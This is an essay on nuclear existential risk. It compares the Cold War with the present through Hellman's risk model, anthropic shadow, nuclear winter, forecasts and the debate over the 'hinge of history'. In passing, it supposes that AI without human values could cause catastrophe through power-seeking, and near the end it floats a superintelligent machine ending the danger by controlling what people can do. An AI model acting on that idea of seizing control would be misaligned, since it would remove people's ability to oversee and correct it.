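Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, tried to avoid a single guess about a single crisis. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) he broke one path to war into stages, as engineers do when they estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station. He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 6% a year. One of the three did so. He then judged that such a crisis would have a 10% to 50% chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and that this first use would have a 10% to 50% chance of leading to all-out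 war:

lowest estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year

highest estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 50% × 50% = 0.5% a year

Hellman left out other paths, such as a false alarm, and thought the total risk was roughly 1% a year. His first two numbers come from history, although from only three events. The last two are judgements about things that have never happened, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

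Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) examined the path that Hellman had left out, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a disaster. In their model, a false alarm has to occur, the officers who check it have to miss the error, and the leaders have to decide to launch before anyone corrects them. The model also distinguishes quiet times from crises, when leaders are more likely to believe an alarm. Petrov's alarm in 1983 came at a tense time, but would have been much more dangerous on 27 October 1962.

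Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett (2018) later listed 14 ways a nuclear war could start and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They did not turn the list into an overall probability, because the incidents are hard to interpret. Each may have ended without nuclear war because people were lucky or because the safeguards worked. To tell which, researchers need to know how many safeguards were left when the incident ended, and historians still disagree about that for both B-59 and Able Archer. Miles similarly argues that there are so few serious cases that a new reading of one can change the whole picture.

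### What 81 years without nuclear war shows

A small annual risk adds up over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of at least one during the 45 years of the Cold War would have been about 36% (1 − 0.99^45). A single crisis with Kennedy's one-in-three odds is about as dangerous as 40 years at 1%.

The table applies the same calculation to other rates and adds the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war if the rate had stayed the same since 1945.

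| Chance of war each year | Chance of war in 45 years | Chance of no war in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.9% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 67% |
| 1% | 36% | 44% |
| 3.7% | 82% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.02% |

The long peace is very strong evidence against a 10% annual risk of nuclear war, because almost no world with that risk would have reached 2026 without one. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the rate that would leave a 5% chance of the observed result, which here is about 3.7% a year (roughly 3 divided by the number of years). But the peace is weak evidence for choosing between lower rates. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.02% a year as at 1%, a rate fifty times higher.

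Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord used for pivotal events in general, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next year at 1/83, or about 1.2%. This is close to Hellman's 1% but doesn't independently confirm it, because Laplace's rule uses no facts about nuclear weapons. It would give the same answer for any event that could have happened in each of the past 81 years but never did.

Both calculations assume a constant rate, which is hard to believe. The American monopoly ruled out a war between nuclear powers for the first four years. More importantly, if the danger fell sharply when the Cold War ended, the quiet years since then are not evidence of how dangerous the Cold War was. Using only its 45 years raises the upper limit to 6.7% a year and the Laplace estimate to 2.1%. These figures are still averages, and a few days in October 1962 may have carried more risk than all of the 1970s.

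### Survivor selection

There is another reason to be wary of using our survival to judge how high the risk was. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the period, so anyone who studies it will find that humanity survived, however dangerous it was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this effect its name and a formula. They were mainly interested in natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a disaster happens in some past period, and Q the chance that humans survive if it does. The chance that people who exist today will find the disaster in their past is:

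PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%, and imagine 100 planets like Earth. The disaster strikes 50 of them and leaves survivors on 5. Humans remain on 55 planets, and they will find traces of the disaster on only 5 of those, or 9%. People who treated that 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The underestimate gets larger as the disaster gets deadlier. If the disaster always killed everyone, people would never find one in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that an estimate based only on the historical record would then deserve no confidence.

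But Q, the chance that some people survive, is high for nuclear war. Suppose the chance of war was 36.4% and Q was 98%. Of 1,000 Earths, 364 would have a war, and people would remain on about 357 of these and on all 636 of the others. A nuclear war would then appear in the history of 35.9% of the inhabited planets, so the selection effect would lower the observed rate by only about one part in 70. If nuclear war had been likely, we should therefore expect to find one in our history, and we don't.

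The effect is larger if we count people instead of planets, because a war would leave fewer people to look back. If each war left a quarter as many people alive in later generations, about 12.5% of the people in those generations, counted across all planets, would have a nuclear war in their past. The risk would then look about a third as high as it was. So survivor selection could matter somewhat for a war that killed most of humanity, but it can't make an enormous risk look small unless the war would have killed nearly everyone.

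In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that there is any such bias, even for disasters that would kill everybody. He thinks a long record of survival is ordinary evidence of safety. Trammell, commenting on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum (Rose 2024), explained the reasoning with an example, simplified here. Either a supervolcano has a 50% chance of ending the world after the first year, or there is no risk, and you think these equally likely. You then find yourself alive in the second year. Survival was twice as probable without the risk, so the probability that the risk was real falls from 50% to 33%. A dry year would justify the same change if the 50% chance were of rain, even though you would have been alive to see the rain.

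Trammell thinks *Anthropic Shadow* makes a correct point, which has nothing to do with observers. The past frequency of an event that has never happened is zero, which is too low an estimate of its risk. The same is true of rain in a place that has been dry since records began. A better estimate starts with a prior and lowers it as time passes without the event, as Laplace's rule does when it gives 1.2% instead of zero.

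Alexander wondered whether the shadow might return if there were many planets. Commenter Lukas Finnveden calculated that it can return slightly under the self-sampling assumption. In his example with two planets, the probability that the risk is high, after a year of survival, is 38.5% under that assumption and 35.7% under the self-indication assumption. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, which follows from the self-sampling assumption. Finnveden doubted that the shadow is ever large in practice.

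The Cold War estimates hardly depend on this dispute, though it matters for supervolcanoes. They need no correction if Thomas is right, and only a tiny one if Ćirković and colleagues are right and some people would almost certainly have survived a nuclear war.

### The likeliest war was not the largest

The number of survivors would have depended partly on when the war took place. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that there were nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1962, almost nine-tenths of them American. The total peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads, more than half of them Soviet. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. By the 1980s it had well over a thousand, most of them carrying several warheads.

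A war over Cuba would therefore have been very one-sided, but still immense. The American war plan at the time called for attacking the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China with more than 3,000 nuclear weapons. Bombs of that era were also much more powerful than later ones. The combined explosive force of the American arsenal peaked in about 1960 and had fallen by roughly three-quarters by the mid-1980s, as more accurate missiles made smaller warheads practical.

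Combining the chance of war in 1962 with the arsenals of 1986 overstates the danger of the Cold War. Suppose, for illustration, that the Cuban crisis had a 10% chance of becoming an all-out war, and that such a war had a 0.5% chance of ending humanity's future. The danger was then 0.05%. Suppose also that the events of autumn 1983 had only a 1% chance of leading to war, but that this war would have been four times as likely to end humanity's future, a 2% chance. The danger was then 0.02%. Multiplying the 10% from 1962 by the 2% from 1983 gives 0.2%, which is too high for either crisis.

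### Nuclear winter

Blast, heat and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the best argument that nuclear war might kill nearly everyone is that it could cause a global famine. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, argued that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and ignored the oceans' warmth and the changing seasons. In 1986 other scientists used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn. Since 2007 researchers using modern climate models have again found severe cooling, which they now think could last about a decade.

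Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If the fires are intense enough, they carry soot up to the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. Sunlight heats the black soot, which makes it rise higher. The soot spreads around the world and dims the sun for years, which shortens the growing season and makes harvests fail in countries that had no part in the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to estimate crops and fish catches, and compared the calories available in each country with what its people need, assuming that international trade in food had stopped. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people through famine. A war between the United States and Russia, in which 4,400 weapons put 150 million tonnes of soot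 into the stratosphere, could kill more than five billion. That would be by far the worst event in human history, but about a billion people would survive it, and Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves.

Critics mostly question how much soot would rise that high. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fire from a Hiroshima-sized bomb, with buildings and vegetation based on a suburb of Atlanta. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and a simulated war with 100 such bombs had little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and two colleagues replied that such a suburb contains too little fuel for a firestorm, unlike the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, and that the simulation stopped too early.

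Past fires provide evidence for both sides. The bomb started a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate, but their smoke stayed too low to do so. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada did rise into the stratosphere, partly because the sun heated the soot, and it remained there for months.

In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review that Congress had requested. The committee examined each step from the choice of targets to the effects on food supplies, and found important gaps in what scientists know, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The famine that Xia and colleagues describe is therefore a serious possibility, but neither certain nor refuted. Reisner's result also concerns a small war with small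 bombs, so it doesn't show that thousands of larger weapons would have been harmless to the climate in 1986.

### Extinction and recovery

To compare killing almost everyone with killing everyone, Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills either 99% or 100% of humanity. MacAskill reports that by the time of a 2015 talk at Oxford, Parfit thought that human history might end soon in many ways, but that "probably nuclear war isn't one of them". He gave no reasons, and he was not an expert on nuclear weapons. But the remark counts against using his "hinge of history" to argue that the Cold War was the most important time in history.

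There are good reasons to agree with him. If a nuclear war had killed 99% of the people alive in 1984, about 48 million would have remained, nearly ten times the world population in 8000 BC, when farming was just beginning. They would also have had libraries, tools and scrap metal. Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, finds it hard to see why New Zealand would not survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact.

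The arguments on the other side are more speculative. A war might lead to epidemics, further wars over food, or the use of biological weapons. Survivors might find it hard to industrialise again, because earlier generations have burned the most accessible coal and oil. They might also rebuild under a brutal government that lasted indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even though people were alive. Nobody has tested these arguments, and MacAskill lists two questions about the resilience of civilisation among the crucial gaps in current knowledge: how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, and how likely survivors would be to recover from a smaller one.

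In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the risk from nuclear weapons by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.074% chance that they would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Specialists in the subject gave medians of 8% and 0.55%.

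Dividing the second answer by the first suggests that the superforecasters thought a catastrophic nuclear war had about a 2% chance of causing extinction, and the specialists about 7%. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. These figures seem high given the argument about New Zealand. People are bad at distinguishing very small probabilities, and nobody can have a track record of predicting extinction. The participants were also thinking of this century's arsenals, which are much smaller than those of the 1980s.

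### The product

The table combines three possible values for each factor. The low column uses the bottom of Hellman's range, which covers only one path to war, and a 0.1% chance that the war would end humanity's future. The 0.1% is an invented figure, chosen to represent someone who shares Parfit's doubt. The middle column uses Hellman's rough total and the superforecasters' ratio. The high column uses the upper limit implied by 81 years without a nuclear war and the specialists' ratio.

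| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of all-out war each year | 0.02% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Chance of war in 45 years | 0.9% | 36% | 82% |
| Chance that the war ends humanity's future | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |
| Danger of the Cold War | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 17 |

The middle column is not a best estimate. Each outer column combines two extreme values, so it is less plausible than either value alone. The ratios in the middle and high columns cover only extinction, and including a chance of permanent collapse would raise them. All three columns treat every war as equally destructive, whether it began in 1962 or 1986.

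The highest result is more than 6,000 times the lowest. The chance of war and the chance that it would end humanity's future contribute almost equally to that range. Better historical evidence could reduce the uncertainty about the chance of war. Documents that settled what happened on B-59, or what Soviet commanders thought in November 1983, might raise or lower the estimate considerably. But even if war had been certain, the danger could not have exceeded the chance that a war would end humanity's future. That limit is 1 in 50 if the chance was 2%, and 1 in 1,000 if it was 0.1%.

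## The Cold War and the present compared

How the Cold War and the present rank depends on whether importance means scale of change, danger or leverage. Both danger figures in the table cover 45 years. The present's figure spreads Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over a century evenly across the years.

| | Cold War | Present | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of change | Includes the end of the transformation that deBoer dates to 1870–1970 | American productivity growing by 2.2% a year, according to The Tribune | The Cold War, unless AI transforms the economy |
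| Danger | 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 17, from Hellman's model, the long peace and a forecasting tournament | 1 in 13, from Ord's estimate | The present, if Ord is right about AI |
| Leverage | Lower than today, according to MacAskill, because people knew less | Higher than in 1970 but lower than it will be, according to MacAskill | The present, if knowledge matters more than acting early |

The Cold War ranks higher on scale of change if we count only what has already happened. The ranking by danger depends much more on a forecast, because Ord attributes almost two-thirds of his total risk to superintelligent AI. Without AI, the figure for the present falls to about 1 in 33, which is within the Cold War's range. That range counts only nuclear war, and its lower end rests partly on an invented number. We can compare the leverage of the two periods without a forecast, but we need one to compare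 either period with the future.

### Whether leverage rises with knowledge

MacAskill's inductive argument, that people gain influence as knowledge grows, ranks the present above the Cold War and the future above the present.

The argument is strongest for the distant past. Educated Europeans in 1600 knew little science, but MacAskill thinks their bad moral beliefs were an even greater handicap. Torture and cruel punishments for heretics were common, so someone trying to do good might have funded more of both. MacAskill allows one possible exception, since people in 1600 could shape values that lasted for centuries, for instance through religious institutions.

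MacAskill finds 1920 and 1970 less clear-cut, because by then people could have known about some of the dangers of new technology. Pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing had already seen possible risks in intelligent machines. MacAskill still thinks we are much better placed than people were then. Decades ago there was little anyone could do about AI or engineered diseases. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s and came to agree on the causes of climate change only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Without that field, MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes.

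Cold War history gives some reason to question this. Russell, Einstein and their co-signatories put preventing extinction first in 1955, although they had no population ethics and did not know about nuclear winter. The danger of fallout was reason enough for them, and learning about nuclear winter would have changed their estimate of the danger more than their advice. MacAskill himself thought it plausible that money spent on reducing existential risk could have done much more in 1960 than today. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer 2026 to 1600, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to 1960.

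As a check, MacAskill also looks at how much good people could do for their contemporaries. In the 1920s nobody had cheap lifesaving medicines to send to the poorest countries. By the 1970s people had them, and some opportunities, such as eradicating smallpox, were extraordinarily good value. But he thinks donors could not have reliably identified those opportunities in advance, given the long history of failed aid projects.

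He expects the trend to continue because later people will have better education and nutrition, more powerful computers and perhaps enhanced minds. He also lists open questions, such as how to forecast more than a few years ahead and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Parfit hoped for this kind of progress, writing in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and might improve greatly. MacAskill points out that this hope conflicts with Parfit's view of the present as the hinge of history. If our descendants will discover serious moral mistakes in what we do, they will be able to spend money better than we can, and our best efforts may even be doing harm.

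MacAskill denies that every generation should save and none should spend, though the argument might seem to imply this. He replies that the growth of knowledge will slow down, and may have been slowing for fifty years. Each generation that waits also leaves less of the future to influence, so at some point waiting will do more harm than good.

### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has shown a trend in influence. MacAskill compares 1600, 1920 and 1970 with today, but says little about whether people in 1920 had more influence than people in 1600. His examples would look the same if influence had been flat for centuries and then jumped in our time. That would make us exceptional among everyone who has lived so far, and MacAskill's own rule about priors is a reason to distrust claims of that kind.

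Mogensen's objection about the hunter-gatherer's ignorance also applies to more recent people. MacAskill says that our probabilities are the ones that count, and by those, someone in 1970 who helped prevent a nuclear war would have done an immense amount of good, whether or not they had heard of nuclear winter.

The same difficulty affects moral error, which MacAskill treats as the most important factor. A merchant in 1600 who thought slavery was natural was unlikely to spend his money on freeing slaves, but if he had, the money would have freed just as many. His beliefs affect what he would choose, but MacAskill's definition ignores what people choose.

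Mogensen's repair judges past people's own choices by our beliefs, so it would take into account both their ignorance and their moral errors. If Russell did call for an attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, money given to that cause would have had negative leverage, judged by what we know now. But the repair requires us to imagine past people trying to do good only by spending directly, which is an odd aim, since some of them might have preferred to save.

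He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to repair. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but doesn't say whether this includes money spent on recruiting them, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful. If investment meant any use of resources for a distant benefit, nearly everything longtermists do would count, because they think nearly all the good they can do is distant. They would then have no choice to make between spending and investing. The campaign that helped bring about the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is hard to classify for this reason. It reduced fallout immediately, and it may also have made later treaties easier.

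Even a clear rise in the returns on spending would not show that we should save. Suppose a unit of money did 2 units of good in 1970, whether spent or invested, and does 6 today either way. Spending has become three times as effective, but neither option is better at either date. Mogensen says that MacAskill needs to compare spending with investing at each date but looks only at spending.

His example is possible, but only if most of the investment's value is lost. If a unit spent today does 6 units of good, somebody in 1970 could have achieved 6 by keeping the money safe for us. At 5% interest, the money would have grown about fifteenfold, enough to do 92 units of good. For investing in 1970 to have been worth only 2 units, about 98% of that value would have had to disappear, because funds failed, heirs spent the money on themselves or later gifts did less good as they grew. So the trend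 favours saving only if the money and the good intentions last long enough, and we can't learn whether they do from MacAskill's historical comparisons.

Mogensen's most basic doubt starts from the fact that earlier people affect later ones and never the other way round, so it is strange to say that we have more influence than the people who decided what we would inherit. MacAskill can say this because his definition excludes much of that inheritance. If people in the 1960s did good by improving our opportunities, abilities or goals, the benefit arguably counts as a return on their investment rather than as part of their leverage. The officials and protesters who established the norm against using nuclear weapons may therefore get little credit for what people do in 2026, even though many of those people might not be alive without that norm.

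In a footnote, MacAskill accepts that earlier people have more of the future ahead of them, but he thinks this makes little difference because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many people ahead of her as the median person does. This count is correct, but it leaves out Shulman's point about pre-emption.

### One dangerous period or two

Parfit's "next few centuries" started in 1984, so they include both the last years of the Cold War and the present. Ord's dangerous period starts in 1945 and hasn't ended. Someone who accepts Ord's dates can say that the nuclear era is the most important time in history and that we are living in it. The dispute is then about which part of the period matters most.

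Others place the start of the time of perils in the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the benefits of scientific research on the assumption that this period will start in 15 years, then tests a start next year. The earlier start makes essentially no difference to the estimate when the level of danger is taken from superforecasters' answers. Either start date would exclude the Cold War from the time of perils.

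Whether the Cold War and the present form a single period depends less on the choice of dates than on whether the same thing could end both dangers. A world authority strong enough to control every dangerous technology might deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI together, and then it makes sense to speak of one period. A reliable way of giving machines human values would do nothing about nuclear weapons. In that case there are two overlapping dangers that began at different times, and people could escape one while the other continued.

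### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk makes survival less valuable, not more, unless the risk is going to fall. He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a 20% risk in every century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. If v is the value of one century, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If we count percentage points instead, a higher risk makes reductions less valuable. The same reduction in percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

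Thorstad then looks for ways to defend the idea that preventing extinction has astronomical value. He first supposes that later centuries are more valuable, perhaps because the population grows. If a century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but less than five when it is 20%. He also considers an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. If the risk is 20% and all centuries are equally valuable, that action is worth five-ninths of a century.

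The most promising way to rescue the argument is to suppose that we live in a time of perils. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the value of an action that lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Each value is given as a number of centuries like the present one.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | If it then falls to 1% a century | If it then falls to 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
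| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 3 |
| Forever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The action has enormous value only if the period of peril is short and the safety that follows is almost perfect. A fall in risk from 20% to 1% would be a remarkable achievement, but not nearly enough.

This applies to the Cold War as much as to the present. Anyone who calls the missile crisis the most important moment in history because humanity might have lost a future of billions of years is assuming that the danger would eventually have passed. The table also gives a reason to rank later generations above those of the Cold War. If there are five perilous centuries, the same reduction in risk is worth 82 centuries to people at the beginning and 200 to people in the last of the five. The later group has fewer dangers left to survive, so it is more likely to reach the safe future it is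 trying to protect.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak. Sagan and Ord hope people will learn to limit dangerous technologies. People have had some success at this, but the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted only about fifty years. To match the last column, safety would have to last thousands of centuries. Parfit hoped that settling other planets would end the danger, but MacAskill thinks this may take tens of thousands of years and would do little to reduce the risk from AI. If so, the perils could last hundreds of centuries, and the value of reducing them now would almost vanish.

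A superintelligent machine with the right values could perhaps end the danger much sooner, by preventing people from misusing any other technology. The case for a short time of perils would then depend on the invention Ord considers the greatest threat.

### Nuclear danger in late 2026

The nuclear era has not ended. The nine nuclear-armed countries had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Of the warheads in 2026, about a sixth of the 1986 total, about 9,745 were available for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

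The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen in most years since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have added new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use has already grown by roughly 130 in a year. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

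New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2023, when Russia refused to continue them (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The United States wants any new agreement to include China, but China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

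On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no talks on reducing weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same vow in 1985, as Croucher notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Leaders still need to repeat it, which is evidence for treating the Cold War and the present as one period, at least with regard to nuclear weapons.

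Forecasters give a nuclear catastrophe a small but far from negligible chance. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on their answers. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster gave 1%, and the median answer from a sample of the American public was 10%.

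Spread over about twenty years, the experts' 5% is roughly 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' 1% is roughly 0.05%. Both are well below the 1% a year that Hellman suggested in 2008 for all-out war, even though the survey also counted much smaller wars. So the annual risk may now be lower than during the Cold War, and today's arsenals would do less damage than those of 1986. But the forecasts come from different people using different methods, and all predate the expiry of New START.

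### Ord's estimates and newer ones

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values. The AI figure also appears in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). By these estimates, AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe. Both estimates are now dated, because he made them before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most of the recent progress in AI.

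The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament saw a much smaller difference than Ord did. The nuclear specialists gave a median 0.55% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI about five times as high, at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Ord's figures aren't directly comparable, because they also include catastrophes that people survive but never recover from. Specialists may also overrate the danger they study, which could affect both of the tournament's estimates.

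Neither group of forecasters in the tournament predicted AI progress well. Longterm Wiki reports that, for advances in AI that later happened, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%. This is a reason to think both groups expected powerful AI too late. It doesn't show that they underestimated the danger, because AI could arrive early and still be controllable.

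All these figures for AI depend on arguments about machines that don't exist yet. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if those arguments fail, the wider case for putting the distant future first is weaker too, because many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. Present problems such as poverty and disease would then deserve a larger share of attention. The argument that the Cold War was the more dangerous time would also be stronger.

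### Spending now or saving for later

Nobody can act in the past, so ranking the Cold War and the present has little direct effect on what anyone should do. But we can still learn from the comparison which kinds of times offer good opportunities. For example, MacAskill suggests that if the founding of the world religions was an especially influential time, later times when new ideologies form may be influential too.

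An altruist who saves money at 5% interest instead of spending it today would have 17,000 times as much after 200 years, but the world economy will grow too, so this may not be a decisive reason to save. MacAskill calculates that if savings grow one percentage point faster than the economy, their share of it will be seven times as large after 200 years. The sevenfold figure is the better guide if influence depends on outspending other people, and the 17,000-fold figure is better if a given sum will still buy the same amount of good.

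A 1% chance each year of losing the whole fund, through confiscation, bad management, human extinction or trustees who stop caring about its purpose, would cancel the sevenfold expected gain over 200 years. Cancelling the 17,000-fold gain would take an annual chance of nearly 5%. Diminishing returns also count against saving, because a fund 17,000 times as large will probably do less than 17,000 times as much good. MacAskill relies on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good that money does depends on how much there is, how quickly its benefits fall off as more of it arrives, and how good the opportunities are at the time.

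MacAskill treats the chance of extinction or lock-in separately from leverage, as a discount on the future, so someone can reject the hinge claim and still have good reason to spend now. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that there is a 5% chance that this century settles humanity's future. If it does, money saved for 200 years will arrive too late. If it doesn't, the savings will be seven times as large a share of the economy. Suppose also that money spent now does good only if the century is decisive. Spending now is then better if, in a decisive century, it would do more than about 130 times as much good as the same share of the economy could do later. Someone who thinks this century may determine everything afterwards could easily accept that factor. With the 17,000-fold figure, the factor would have to be more than 300,000.

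The American monopoly on the bomb is a historical test case for whether to spend money now or save it for later. Money that an altruist invested in 1946 at 5% would be worth about fifty times as much today. The altruist should still have spent it in 1946 if Stimson's approach could have prevented the arms race, because even fifty times the money cannot buy that opportunity now. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that no campaign could have produced an agreement, it would have been better to save the money for us. The experts of 1946 could not tell which was true, and historians still disagree.

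People can save for the future by developing ideas as well as by keeping money in a fund. In a 2020 interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris), MacAskill said that it is very hard to influence events one or two hundred years ahead, but that creating ideas that spread over time has a good record of doing so. He therefore thought effective altruists should stop trying to grow as fast as possible, like a start-up racing its competitors, and concentrate on getting their ideas and culture right. Ideas can also survive the loss of a fund, though the people who inherit them may change them.
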